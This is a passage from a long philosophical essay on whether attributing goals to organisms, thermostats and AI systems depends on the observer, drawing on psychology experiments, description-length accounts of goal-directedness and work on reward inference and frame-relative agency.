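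Okasha argues that attributing goals to an organism adds something to talk of functions. Each trait can have its own function, but a goal belongs to the whole organism, and attributing one makes sense only if the organism's traits mostly serve the same end, which he calls unity of purpose. Organisms usually have this unity because they have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their genes, and he says that describing them as agents captures "a real pattern in nature".

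Dennett could ask why a real pattern should be called only a heuristic. Okasha would answer that a worker honeybee that eats other workers' eggs does not want anything and is merely responding to its hormones. The two philosophers therefore agree that the pattern exists but disagree about whether wanting requires a suitable inner state.

Biologists can also discover cases where an organism lacks unity of purpose. In some fruit flies, a variant of the X chromosome destroys sperm that carry a Y chromosome. This spreads the variant but leaves the male with far fewer working sperm. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there, where a sheep may eat it. If we assume that the ant is trying to survive and reproduce, we can predict its foraging but not its climb. We can predict the climb if we assume that the fluke is trying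 to get into a sheep, which it must do to complete its life cycle.

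## Would a goal disappear if we understood the mechanism?

A biologist who knew exactly how the fluke acts on the ant's nervous system could predict the evening climb without supposing that the fluke wants anything. Perhaps all goals are like this. If we extend Rovelli's view of agency to goals, they are placeholders for causes we have not worked out or cannot follow. The argument for this view has three premises:

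1. We describe systems by goals when their causes are too complex or too hidden for us to use.
2. An observer who knew all the causes and had unlimited computing power would not need such descriptions.
3. If that observer can do without a description, it does not pick out a property of the system.

The second and third premises alone imply that having a goal is never a property of a system. The first is a psychological claim that experiments can test, and it explains why people still talk about goals so readily.

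### When people see goals

In the best-known experiments on this subject, described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) used a film of about two and a half minutes in which cardboard shapes (a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc) move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others described living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story.

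The viewers also largely agreed with one another. Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 women, to treat the shapes as persons and then asked questions about them. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 thought the disc had gone into the house for protection or out of fear. A third group, of 44, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, Man escapes from a cell that represents Fate and then meets Woman and Evil.

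These results support the first premise only in part. The viewers could not see what was moving the cardboard. Heider and Simmel knew what had moved it, but they too wrote that the triangles "fight" and that one "chases" the disc. They explained that a purely geometrical description would be "too complicated and too difficult to understand". Complexity can therefore lead people to speak of goals even when they know the causes.

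Infants seem to respond to something more specific than either complexity or hidden causes. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reviews a series of experiments that began with *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, by Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues. Infants repeatedly watched an animation in which a ball jumped over an obstacle to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. In one new film the ball made the same jump, and in another it went straight to the other ball. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. At 9 and 12 months they looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new.

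*Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* reports the same pattern in a replication. Infants tested in person looked at the needless jump for an average of 16.25 seconds and at the straight path for 11.35 seconds. Infants tested online averaged 19.68 and 14.08 seconds, respectively.

In a control version of the original experiments, the obstacle stood behind the ball from the beginning, so the first jump was as unnecessary as the later one. Infants who had watched this version showed no sign of treating the second ball as the goal. This counts against the first premise. The infants knew equally little about what moved the ball in both versions, but they treated its movement as goal-directed only in the original, where the obstacle stood between the balls and jumping was an efficient way to reach the second one.

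Efficiency also mattered to infants when nothing on the screen reached a goal. Twelve-month-olds watched a large ball follow a small one. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap, the large ball went around, and both left the screen. When the experimenters widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. In another study, 14-month-olds watched an adult light up an object by touching it with his head. Most later copied him if his hands had been free, but only a minority did if his hands had been busy holding a blanket. The infants who saw him holding the blanket seem to have assumed that he used his head because his hands were busy, while their own were free.

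*Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999) concludes that this early reasoning applies a principle rather than depending on recognising people or animals by their features. Csibra calls the principle a teleological stance. It resembles Dennett's intentional stance but relates only an action, its surroundings and its end state, without attributing beliefs or desires.

Studies of how adults judge machines give the first premise better support. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) asked 63 students how often their computers went wrong and how far the computers seemed to have beliefs and desires of their own. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.34. Among another 49 students, how often a computer malfunctioned correlated at 0.52 with how far it seemed to have "a mind of its own". A computer's age or a student's dislike of it might explain both correlations,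 so Waytz and colleagues also ran an experiment.

In one experiment, 32 people read descriptions of 30 gadgets, half in a predictable version and half in an unpredictable one. One gadget was Clocky, a furry alarm clock that makes it hard to keep pressing the snooze button. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them. In the unpredictable version, it did one or the other and the owner could not control which. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much each gadget seemed to have a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The average was 2.02 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for predictable ones.

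The difference is only a third of a point, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale. The descriptions also changed who was in control, so participants may reasonably have thought that a clock has more of a mind of its own if its owner cannot control what it does. Participants were also rating minds and feelings, and since Clocky gets people out of bed in either version, a question about its goal might have produced no difference. Further experiments by Waytz and colleagues fit the first premise more closely. People attributed more humanlike states to a thing when they had an incentive to predict it accurately, and attributing these states made the thing seem more predictable.

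Some recent work extends these questions to AI. If someone greets a latecomer with "You are always so punctual!", we assume the speaker is being ironic and has not made a mistake. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) used event-related potentials, changes in the brain's electrical activity following a stimulus, to examine whether people assume the same of an AI companion. As the title indicates, they do so in part.

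### Why these experiments do not settle the matter

As with ELIZA, whether people attribute a goal to something is a separate question from whether it has one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports the philosopher Montemayor's argument that the language model GPT-3 had no communicative intentions, because it had no communicative goals or motivations. The irony study measured people's brains, so it does not count for or against this argument.

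The experiments do weaken the evidence from viewers' impressions. If viewers would see a chase in Heider and Simmel's film whether or not there was one, their seeing it is weak evidence of a chase, and we have to find out what else was happening. The triangle's path fitted the disc's path because the film-makers arranged both. If the disc had slipped across the glass plate between exposures, the triangle would have stayed where it was until someone moved it. A dog chasing a cat might have prompted the same judgment, but the dog would have turned in response to the cat.

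Infants attend to something similar when they compare a jump with an obstacle. An efficient path around an obstacle is better evidence of a goal than the observer's ignorance of the mechanism, because it shows how the movement fits its surroundings. It doesn't prove there is a goal, since an animator can draw the same path for a ball that has no goal.

### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

To assess the second premise, we have to clarify what it means to need a description. In *Goal-directedness via explanations*, a series of posts on the online forum LessWrong, Rogers (2022) aimed to define goal-directedness precisely enough to analyse arguments about the risks of AI. The working definition is that behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that explaining it by a goal is better than explaining it in other ways, where a better explanation is more accurate, more powerful and less complex.

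Accuracy is how well the predictions match what happens. Suppose we check a heater six times and record each time whether it is on or off. There are 2⁶, or 64, possible records. An explanation divides a total probability of 1 among them, and in this simple case

accuracy = the probability that the explanation gives to the record we obtain

Someone who thinks the heater switches at random gives every record a probability of 1/64. An explanation that gets every setting right scores 1.

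An explanation's power is how informative it is. "The heater is on at the first check" is compatible with 32 records, so if we treat them as equally likely, it scores only 1/32 even when it is true. An explanation can also lack power because it covers only some aspects of the behaviour or applies only in some circumstances. For example, the theory of gravity helps to predict the vertical motion of a charged particle in a vertical magnetic field, but is little help in predicting its horizontal motion.

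Complexity usually means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, which depends on the programming language. In a language with single instructions for multiplying by 8 and by 3, it takes one instruction to multiply by 8 and two to multiply by 9. In a language that can only double and triple, it takes three instructions to multiply by 8 and still two to multiply by 9. So which operation is simpler depends on the language. The choice of language hardly matters for long programs, because a translator of fixed length can convert one general-purpose language into another. But a thermostat is so simple that the translator may be longer than the program that explains it.

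Complexity also depends on what we already know. The conditional complexity of x given y, written C(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x with y as input. If x is a copy of y, the program only has to print its input. If y is unrelated to x, C(x | y) is about the same as the complexity of x alone.

Let M be a complete description of a deterministic system, its surroundings and the laws that govern them, and let B be the system's behaviour. Then C(B | M) is close to zero, because a short program can produce B by running M forwards. For an observer who already has M, a goal explains nothing more about B, so the second premise is true in this sense.

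Let G be a statement of the outcome that the system reaches from many starting points and after many disturbances. Once we specify which starting points and disturbances to try, a short program can also work out G from M by simulating them all, so C(G | M) is close to zero too. The reason the all-knowing observer does not need to be told the goal is that what she knows already includes it, not that there is no goal.

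To do without the goal, an observer would need unlimited knowledge as well as unlimited computing power. Rogers conceded to a reader that the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, would count as a very good explanation of any behaviour if we ignored that nobody could compute its predictions. But predicting behaviour from physical laws also requires a starting state, and a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. Even with unlimited computing power, an observer who had to measure and record the state of every molecule in the room would save a great deal of work by noting that the thermostat keeps the room near 20 °C.

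On Rogers's definition, whether learning about a mechanism could make a goal disappear depends on which other explanations we compare the goal with. Rogers expected that new information might reveal or remove apparent goal-directedness. For example, an agent that picks up only some of a set of seemingly identical objects looks erratic until we learn that it takes those with a hidden property. Conversely, someone may discover a rule that is shorter than the goal and predicts equally well. If we compare the goal only with explanations that people have thought of, the system becomes less goal-directed when the rule is discovered. If we compare it with all possible explanations, the rule was already among them, and the discovery changes only our estimate of how goal-directed the system is. The second comparison is closer to what people usually mean by a property of a system, although nobody can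 carry it out completely.

### Two equally short descriptions of a thermostat

The thermostat provides a close contest. Suppose that at our six checks the sensor reads 15, 18, 19, 21, 22 and 24 °C, and that the heater is on for the first three and off for the rest. We could explain this with either of two statements:

- The device turns the heater on when the sensor is below 20 °C, and off otherwise.
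- The device chooses whichever setting brings the sensor closer to 20 °C.

The rule and the goal both predict all six settings, so each has an accuracy of 1. They are also about equally complex, because each needs a target temperature and one fact about direction. The rule must specify which side of 20 °C turns the heater on, and the goal predicts nothing until we add that the heater warms the room. On these six observations, the thermostat does not count as goal-directed under Rogers's definition, because the goal explains its behaviour no better than the rule.

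What an observer already knows can break the tie between the goal and the rule. A tenant who knows that heaters warm rooms can leave that fact out of her description, so the goal is shorter for her. An engineer with the wiring diagram already has the rule, so the rule is shorter for her. They could therefore reach different verdicts on the same thermostat, as we would expect from the opacity argument. But they would have no reason to keep disagreeing once each had stated her assumptions, because C(x | y) does not depend on who calculates it.

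Further observations can also distinguish between the two explanations. If the heated room from the earlier example is at 20.3 °C, ten minutes later it will be at about 20.8 °C with the heater on and 18.8 °C with it off. A device that chose whichever setting left the room closer to the target temperature after ten minutes would turn the heater on, but the thermostat leaves it off, as the rule predicts.

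The rule also predicts the device's behaviour better than the goal does if someone connects the same switch to an air conditioner. The device then turns on the cooling when the room is already too cold, and the goal does not predict this.

A more elaborate controller could try each setting for a minute, measure which way the temperature moves, and keep the setting that brings the sensor reading closer to 20 °C. It would work with a heater or an air conditioner. The goal covers both cases, whereas a rule like the thermostat's would need a separate version for each machine. We could write a single rule for the controller, but it would have to include bringing the reading closer to 20 °C, so a full description of this mechanism contains the goal.

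### The wasp in the trap

We can also infer the wrong goal by choosing the one that best fits the behaviour. Suppose a wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar water and dies there. We have good reason to think it was after the sugar. But a wasp that was perfectly good at collecting sugar would have stayed out of the trap, because dying there prevents it from collecting more. So if we assume that an agent always does what best serves its goal, "it wants to end up in the trap" fits the flight better than "it wants sugar".

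Rogers deals with this by adding the wasp's limitations to the explanation. The observer's model of the world includes the fact that wasps rarely escape from the trap. The explanation assigns the wasp the same model, except that the wasp overestimates its chance of getting out. Given that model, flying in is a sensible way to bring food back to the nest. This adds only the complexity needed to turn the observer's model into the wasp's, which is a use of relative complexity.

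The longer explanation is worth its extra length when we have more than one kind of observation. Suppose we watch wasps make ten flights to a trap and ten to an open dish of sugar water, from which they return to their nest. The goal of ending up in a trap explains the ten flights to the trap but not the ten to the dish. The goal of getting sugar, together with one mistaken belief about traps, explains all twenty, and we need to state that belief only once however many flights we watch.

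The same problem arises with a weak chess program that loses most of its games. If we look only at results, losing seems to be its goal. If we instead assume that its goal is to win but that it can look only two moves ahead, we can also explain why it takes undefended pieces and misses traps that take more than two moves.

If an explanation can include limitations, it can include absurd ones. Rogers discusses an example from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent always chooses the worst action for its goal. We could say that the wasp wants to avoid sugar but always chooses the worst way to do so. This predicts the same flights as saying that it wants sugar and chooses well, and it is barely longer, so we cannot choose between the two explanations by accuracy or simplicity. A third explanation leaves out the goal and says that the wasp flies towards the smell of sugar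 and does not turn back. Rogers thought that how to judge explanations between these extremes might be a crux for the whole subject.

The perfect bungler seems less of a problem if goal-directedness is about what behaviour is organised towards. A wasp that reliably fails to avoid sugar, in every situation, is organised towards getting it, whatever goal we assign it. The explanation based on smell is a more serious rival because it makes different predictions. If an experimenter separated the smell from the sugar, a wasp that merely followed the smell would keep following it, whereas one that learned from its mistakes might stop. Knowing more about the wasp's nervous system would help us decide which explanation is right, without making the question pointless.

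### Transparent systems with goals and opaque systems without

A system can keep its goal after we understand its mechanism. Anyone can take the cover off an old mechanical thermostat, watch the metal strip bend and see the contact open. The thermostat still offsets changes in the weather and holds the room near 20 °C, and someone who knows how it works may still say that it is trying to keep the room warm. If we attributed goals to systems only because we didn't understand them, we would expect the thermostat's goal to disappear once we did.

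Someone might object that a thermostat is too simple to have a goal in the first place. A short search program is a better test. Take the corridor of three squares, with a mouse in the first square and cheese in the third, and suppose that a program controls the mouse. The program lists every plan of two moves, works out where each would end, and carries out the one that ends at the cheese:

| Plan | Where the mouse ends |
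|---|---|
| left, left | first square |
| left, right | second square |
| right, left | first square |
| right, right | third square |

With the cheese in the third square, the program chooses to go right twice. If someone moves the cheese to the second square before the program starts, it chooses left and then right, because going left from the first square leaves the mouse where it is. A reader can check every step, so the causes of the program's choice are visible and simple. The choice still depends on where each plan would lead. If anything, reading the program makes it easier to say what it is organised towards.

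Some opaque systems, however, show no sign of a goal. Fast water flowing past a bridge pier breaks up into eddies. Physicists have known the equations for such flows since the nineteenth century, but tiny differences upstream grow so quickly that nobody can predict where a particular eddy will be a few minutes later. This doesn't make anyone think the eddy is trying to get somewhere. If we push it aside with an oar, nothing in the water brings it back to its earlier course.

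A scrambling function is an even clearer case. SHA-256, for example, turns a text of any length into a string of 256 ones and zeros, and changing one letter of the text changes about half of the string. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs has no practical way of predicting the next output, but different texts don't lead to a common outcome. The strings look random, and attributing a simple goal to the function would predict them no better than tossing 256 coins.

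People are more willing to see goals in a system when they don't understand how it works, and some of those goals do disappear once they do. In a passage quoted by Waytz and colleagues, David Hume wrote in 1757 that people who do not know the causes of events soon ascribe to those causes "thought and reason and passion". Sailors did this when they blamed a storm on an angry god. Meteorologists gave us a reason to stop, because they found nothing in the storm that would have adjusted to sink a ship that changed course. When engineers explained the homing torpedo, they did find such an adjustment. Understanding a mechanism can therefore remove a goal or confirm it, depending on what the mechanism is.

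### Would temperature disappear too?

The third premise would rule out more than goals. An observer who could track every molecule in air at 20 °C could predict everything the air does without mentioning its temperature. The air would still be at 20 °C, and she could calculate this from the average kinetic energy of a molecule's movement through space, which is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules at that temperature. If anything she can leave out of her predictions is not a property of the system, then air has no temperature or pressure, and there is no real difference between ice and water.

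A supporter of the argument could accept this and say that only the basic constituents of physics are real. This position is consistent, but it makes goals and the weather equally unreal, so it does not show that goals in particular depend on observers.

It would be more reasonable to claim only that whatever an all-knowing observer can do without is not an additional cause alongside the mechanism. This seems right for the thermostat, since the bending strip switches the heater on and the goal is not a second cause. But Nagel could agree with this weaker premise, which conflicts only with views like Tugby's, on which goals do not reduce to mechanism. Even there, appealing to the observer does not settle the issue, because Tugby could say that someone who left out goals would not know everything.

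A similar dispute arises over AI systems. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that these systems are really just mechanistic devices, and that speaking as if they were intentional agents is merely a useful heuristic. It replies that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating them as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents, and that treating them this way may even be indispensable for explaining what they do. Usefulness cannot be what makes a system an agent, because an all-knowing observer would not need to treat it as one, and the system is the same whoever observes it. Usefulness is more convincing as evidence, at least that a system's behaviour is organised towards an outcome, because treating the system as an agent would not keep producing correct predictions unless there were a real pattern in its behaviour.

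One can fairly object to comparing goals with temperature. Physicists agree on how to calculate a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules, but there is no such agreement about goals. The heated room's persistence was 0.6 or 1, depending on whether the analyst included severe frost. This disagreement does not depend on ignorance of the mechanism, because two analysts who knew everything about the room could still choose different lists of disturbances.

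Even temperature requires some choices. A cylinder of gas on a moving train has more kinetic energy, measured from the platform, than the same cylinder standing still. Physicists don't call it hotter, because they subtract the motion of the gas as a whole and count only what remains. So they have to decide which molecules belong to the gas before they can calculate its temperature. After that, the answer is the same for someone who can track every molecule and someone who has only a thermometer.

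## Does every goal attribution rest on a chosen description?

Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that anyone who asks whether a system has agency must make a choice about each of four requirements, and that the answer can change with each choice. The requirements are that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They come from the 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, whose last requirement Abel and colleagues split in two.

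### Four commitments

An observer must decide where the system ends. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. If we drew the thermostat's boundary to include the tenant who turns the dial, the system would no longer have a fixed target of 20 °C, because she turns the dial down when she puts on a jumper.

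A bird that flaps its wings is the source of its own movement, unlike a wall that collapses under a wrecking ball. To say whether a thermostat is more like the bird or the wall, we need a causal model, and someone has to choose its variables. Abel and colleagues rely on an intervention test from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which identifies agents only relative to a choice of variables. From a model that contains only the outdoor temperature and the room temperature, we can learn that the weather hardly affects the room, but nothing in the model acts. Once we add the sensor and the heater, we can see that they keep the room's temperature steady.

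Abel and colleagues point out that we could say even a broken thermostat, stuck on an output of 20 °C, has the goal of setting the room to 20 °C. We could also say that a rock is trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such cases, we need a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

The thermostat's output changes whenever the room crosses 20 °C, but its rule never changes. Whether it adapts therefore depends on whether adaptation requires a change of rule or only a change of output.

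Two of these commitments, the boundary and the variables, determine what we are measuring, like the choice between measuring a passenger's speed from the carriage and from the track. The other two partly determine what our words mean. Two people can agree about every movement of the thermostat's switch and still disagree about whether the thermostat "adapts", much as astronomers disagreed about whether Pluto is a planet.

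Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work, but that proof would need a step missing from their summary. They infer that agency depends on the frame because each of its conditions does, but a combination of frame-dependent facts can be the same in every frame. Whether a passenger is moving north depends on the frame, and so does whether she is moving south, but she cannot be doing both in any one frame. The proof therefore needs a system that meets all four conditions in one frame and fails at least one in another. The thermostat is such a system if we change only the meaning of "adapt" and keep the other choices fixed, but that example shows only that the word has two meanings.

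### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Two simple constructions show why a principle about goals is needed. In one, every action in every situation earns a reward of 0, so every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal. In the other, the system earns 1 for doing what it actually does and 0 for anything else. A working thermostat, a broken one and a heater that switches at random each maximise a reward of this second kind, defined by the settings they actually produced.

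Both constructions are useless as explanations. The zero reward fits every possible record of the heater, so it predicts nothing. The tailor-made reward fits only one record, but we have to know that record before we can write the reward. The reward is therefore no shorter than a description of the behaviour that mentions no goal.

This problem bears on coherence arguments in AI safety, which are meant to show that a very capable AI system must be goal-directed. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap she prefers. If she starts with an apple, a trader can sell her a cherry, then a banana, then her own apple back, and keep three pennies. A very capable system would avoid such losses, and theorems in decision theory state that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were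 maximising expected utility.

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, rejects that conclusion. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the argument as saying that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. Grace (2021) illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximises a utility function that gives 1 if it makes exactly the twitches it makes. The *Comment* accepts that the argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

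McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a more general result. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and who may attribute to it both a goal and beliefs about its environment, true or false. They show that every system behaves optimally given at least one such combination of goal and beliefs, although the combination may be trivial. For example, the theorist can always say the system believes that nothing it does affects its chance of success.

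McGregor and colleagues also show that a system can be the only one that behaves optimally for some combination if and only if it is deterministic. A heater that tosses a coin to choose between "on" and "off" can't be the only optimal one. If tossing the coin is the best policy, both settings must be equally good whenever it tosses, so a heater that is always on would do just as well. Deterministic and random systems really do differ, but the difference doesn't separate systems with goals from those without, because a heater stuck on "on" is also deterministic.

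We learn more about a system by attributing a goal to it if we restrict what the goal can depend on. Suppose a mouse in the three-square corridor can go left, go right or stay where it is, and it paces back and forth between the first two squares. A reward for pacing fits this behaviour. But if the reward can depend only on which square the mouse is in, no reward makes pacing better than every alternative. If one of the two squares is worth more, the mouse would do better to stay there, and if they are worth the same, staying in either is as good as pacing. The mouse's behaviour is therefore evidence against all goals of this kind. Someone has to choose the restriction, but it is a natural one if a goal is an outcome that behaviour brings about.

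### Separating preferences from mistakes

People make mistakes, so we can't assume they always choose what is best for their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether we could work out a person's goals and mistakes together by looking for the simplest explanation of their behaviour. They divided an explanation into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. A pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

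Their argument has five steps:

1. Assume that we already know the whole policy, so that no further observation of the person can help.
2. Any reward function fits. Whatever R is, we can pair it with a planner that ignores R and always produces π.
3. Suppose we prefer simpler pairs, where simplicity is the length of the shortest program. Every pair that fits contains enough information to work out π, since we only have to apply p to R. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
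4. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as π, because a short program can build them from it. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also gives a pair about as simple as the original, but with the opposite preferences.
5. A pair that people would find reasonable is probably much more complex, because it has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

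The following pairs all produce the same settings of an ordinary thermostat connected to a heater. The first three correspond to the absurd pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann.

| What the thermostat supposedly wants | How it supposedly chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing; every reward is 0 | Turns the heater on below 20 °C and off otherwise, whatever the rewards |
| To follow its on/off rule | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
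| To break its on/off rule | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| A sensor reading close to 20 °C | Moves the reading towards what it wants |
| A sensor reading far from 20 °C | Moves the reading away from what it wants |

The fifth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They support it with examples of how complicated human error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to say how much of each price was a mistake. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational. These examples show that a reasonable pair must be complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If people do pursue rewards in a biased way, describing the rewards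 and the biases might be one of the shortest ways to describe their behaviour.

The result for the reversed pair is more secure, because that pair needs only a few extra instructions for the minus signs. It still depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is the single symbol "0". Choosing that language, however, would mean deciding in advance which pair to favour.

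One might object that the same trick works in physics, where we could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that ever happens. But physicists can usually run a new experiment for which rival theories predict different results. Armstrong and Mindermann rule that out for behaviour by assuming that we already know what the person would do in every situation.

The result does little harm for the thermostat, because its sensor reading stays near 20 °C in all five rows, and it does little harm for the wasp that always fails to avoid sugar. The problem is much more serious for a smoker who has tried to quit six times. Her behaviour reliably leads to another cigarette, which fits both a wish to smoke and a wish to quit that she keeps failing to act on. To help her, we would need to know which of these attributions is wrong.

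Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's preferences and errors, so they must share some assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour.

### Many beginnings and few endings

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, approaches a similar question from physics. In goal-directed behaviour, many initial states lead to a few final ones, so the final state does not reveal where the system started. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so someone who knew the exact state of everything could calculate every earlier state. Samengo infers that the information about the starting point must have left the system, and that a goal appears only if the observer draws the system's boundary to exclude the place where that information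 went.

Her main example is Maxwell's demon, a creature imagined by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A gas fills two chambers joined by a small door, and the demon opens the door only for molecules moving from right to left. Eventually all the gas is on the left. If we count only which side each molecule is on, three molecules have eight (2³) possible arrangements at the start and one at the end. The gas has lost three bits of information, so its entropy, which here measures how many states it could be in, has fallen. But the demon had to remember which molecules it let through, so its memory could now be in any of eight states. The gas behaves as if it wants to be on the left if we draw the boundary around it alone, but if we include the demon, the information is still there and the entropy has not changed.

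The heated room works in much the same way. It ends up near 20 °C whether it starts at 5 °C or 15 °C, so a thermometer reading the next day does not show the starting temperature, but the fuel gauge does, because the heater ran longer after the colder start.

Samengo concludes that "purposeful agents do not exist per se" and are mental constructs of observers. This goes further than the example warrants. An observer who includes the demon can still calculate that the gas alone ends up on the left from any starting arrangement, and she will get the same answer as an observer who considers only the gas. Choosing a boundary determines which fact we describe, but it doesn't create the fact. Samengo compares observers to photographers, who choose which part of a scene to bring into focus, but that choice doesn't determine what the scene contains.

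Elsewhere in the essay she takes a more balanced position, saying that "merits are shared" between the observer and the world, since the tree of life grows whether or not anyone divides it into agents. She also gives a reason not to see goals everywhere. If the demon stops working at weekends, someone who thinks the gas itself wants to be on the left will make wrong predictions on Saturday.

Her criterion is too easy to meet, which raises the equilibrium problem again. She holds that we can ascribe a goal to any subsystem whose entropy falls. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature however hot it was, and information about its original temperature passes into the air as heat. The coffee loses this information just as the heated room does, but nothing in the coffee compensates for anything.

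### From relative to arbitrary

Abel and colleagues often call the choice of a frame arbitrary. This could mean that the system does not determine the choice, or that there is no good reason to prefer one frame to another. Their examples support the first claim, but the second does not follow from it. For example, nothing about a train passenger determines whether we should measure her speed from the carriage or the track. But if she walks into a carriage door, a doctor who wants to know how badly she was hurt has good reason to choose the carriage.

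On several formal accounts, goals are relative to a chosen description, but this does not make them arbitrary. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, let the observer choose a "good set" of states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. A thermostat is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the system never leaves once it is there.

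In the heated room example, the street is at 5 °C and a thermostat sets the heater every ten minutes. If the good set is 18 to 22 °C, the thermostat qualifies, because a room between 18.5 and 20.5 °C will stay in that range. If the good set is 19 to 25 °C, the same thermostat fails, because whenever the warming room reaches 20 °C, the heater stays off for ten minutes and the temperature drops below 19 °C. A thermostat that checked every minute would pass. Once the observer has chosen a range, the physics of the room determines whether the thermostat keeps the room within it.

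Virgo and colleagues say that the goals and beliefs in such an interpretation belong to the observer "as much as to the agent itself" but that the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real. Their definition does not solve the triviality problem, because an observer could still choose "below 50 °C" as the good set.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) builds more choices into the definition of an agent, including what counts as outside the system, how finely we describe it and how far ahead we look. One of its conditions is that the system's actions can change what we observe outside. Suppose the room is at 20.3 °C and our thermometer shows only whole degrees. After ten seconds it will read 20 whether the heater is on or off, so the heater seems to make no difference. After ten minutes it will read 21 if the heater is on and 19 if it is off. The paper treats these choices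 as part of specifying what we are studying, not as "an arbitrary observer effect", and compares systems only when the choices match.

Whether a system fits a given interpretation can have a definite answer. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) argues this for interpretations that attribute beliefs, but adds that several interpretations may fit the same system, and that the system's dynamics alone cannot show which is correct.

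Other researchers want agency to depend less on interpretation. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) favours an account in which the agent itself determines what it does, through laws that hold for the agent at a coarse-grained level, one that leaves out microscopic detail. Someone still has to choose which detail to leave out, but that need not be a serious problem, any more than it is for temperature. *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, on the science writer Philip Ball's website, similarly compares agency to phase transitions such as freezing, which are real even though they arise from interactions between molecules.

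### Attributions that survive a change of frame

We can reduce the observer's influence by looking for claims that stay true when we change the frame. The heated room's persistence score depends on how much frost the analyst includes, but some comparisons are much more stable.

Consider two rooms, one with the thermostat and one with the plain heater, which keeps its room 10 degrees warmer than the street. An analyst lists some outdoor temperatures, lets each room settle, and records the furthest it gets from 20 °C. If the only temperature on the list is 10 °C, the plain heater wins, because its room settles at exactly 20 °C while the thermostat's room swings about a degree either way. But that list contains no change in the weather. If the coldest and warmest temperatures on the list are at least five degrees apart, the thermostat wins every time:

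- Between 0 and 20 °C outside, the thermostat's room stays within 2 degrees of 20 °C. The plain heater's room misses by at least 2.5 degrees at one end of the list or the other.
- Below 0 °C or above 20 °C, the thermostat's room misses too, but the plain heater's room misses by 10 degrees more.

Two analysts could use completely different lists of this kind, report different scores, and still agree on which room holds 20 °C better.

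Most other targets don't pass this test. Which room holds 15 °C better, for example, depends on the list. With 3 and 8 °C on the list, the plain heater's room settles at 13 and 18 °C, so it is never more than 3 degrees off, while the thermostat's room is at times more than 5 degrees off. With −10 and 15 °C on the list, the thermostat does better. The comparison therefore gives us a reason to say that the thermostat is organised towards 20 °C and not 15 °C, and that reason doesn't depend on which list we choose. It still depends on our choosing to look at temperature and to compare the thermostat with that particular heater.

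We also had to exclude a list with only one temperature. If we could reject any frame that gave an unwelcome answer, every attribution would hold in every "reasonable" frame. This exclusion is fair because we can justify it without knowing which room it favours. A test of how a system responds to changes has to include some changes. We can exclude a reward copied from the behaviour it is supposed to explain for the same kind of reason.

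Agreement among people is a less reliable guide to whether a system has goals. The shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe may help us understand one another, but a shared assumption also led almost everyone who watched Heider and Simmel's film to see cardboard triangles, which have no goals, as fighting.

Abel and colleagues suggest another standard, taken from Dennett, which is to choose the frame that predicts or explains best. They leave open how to make this precise.

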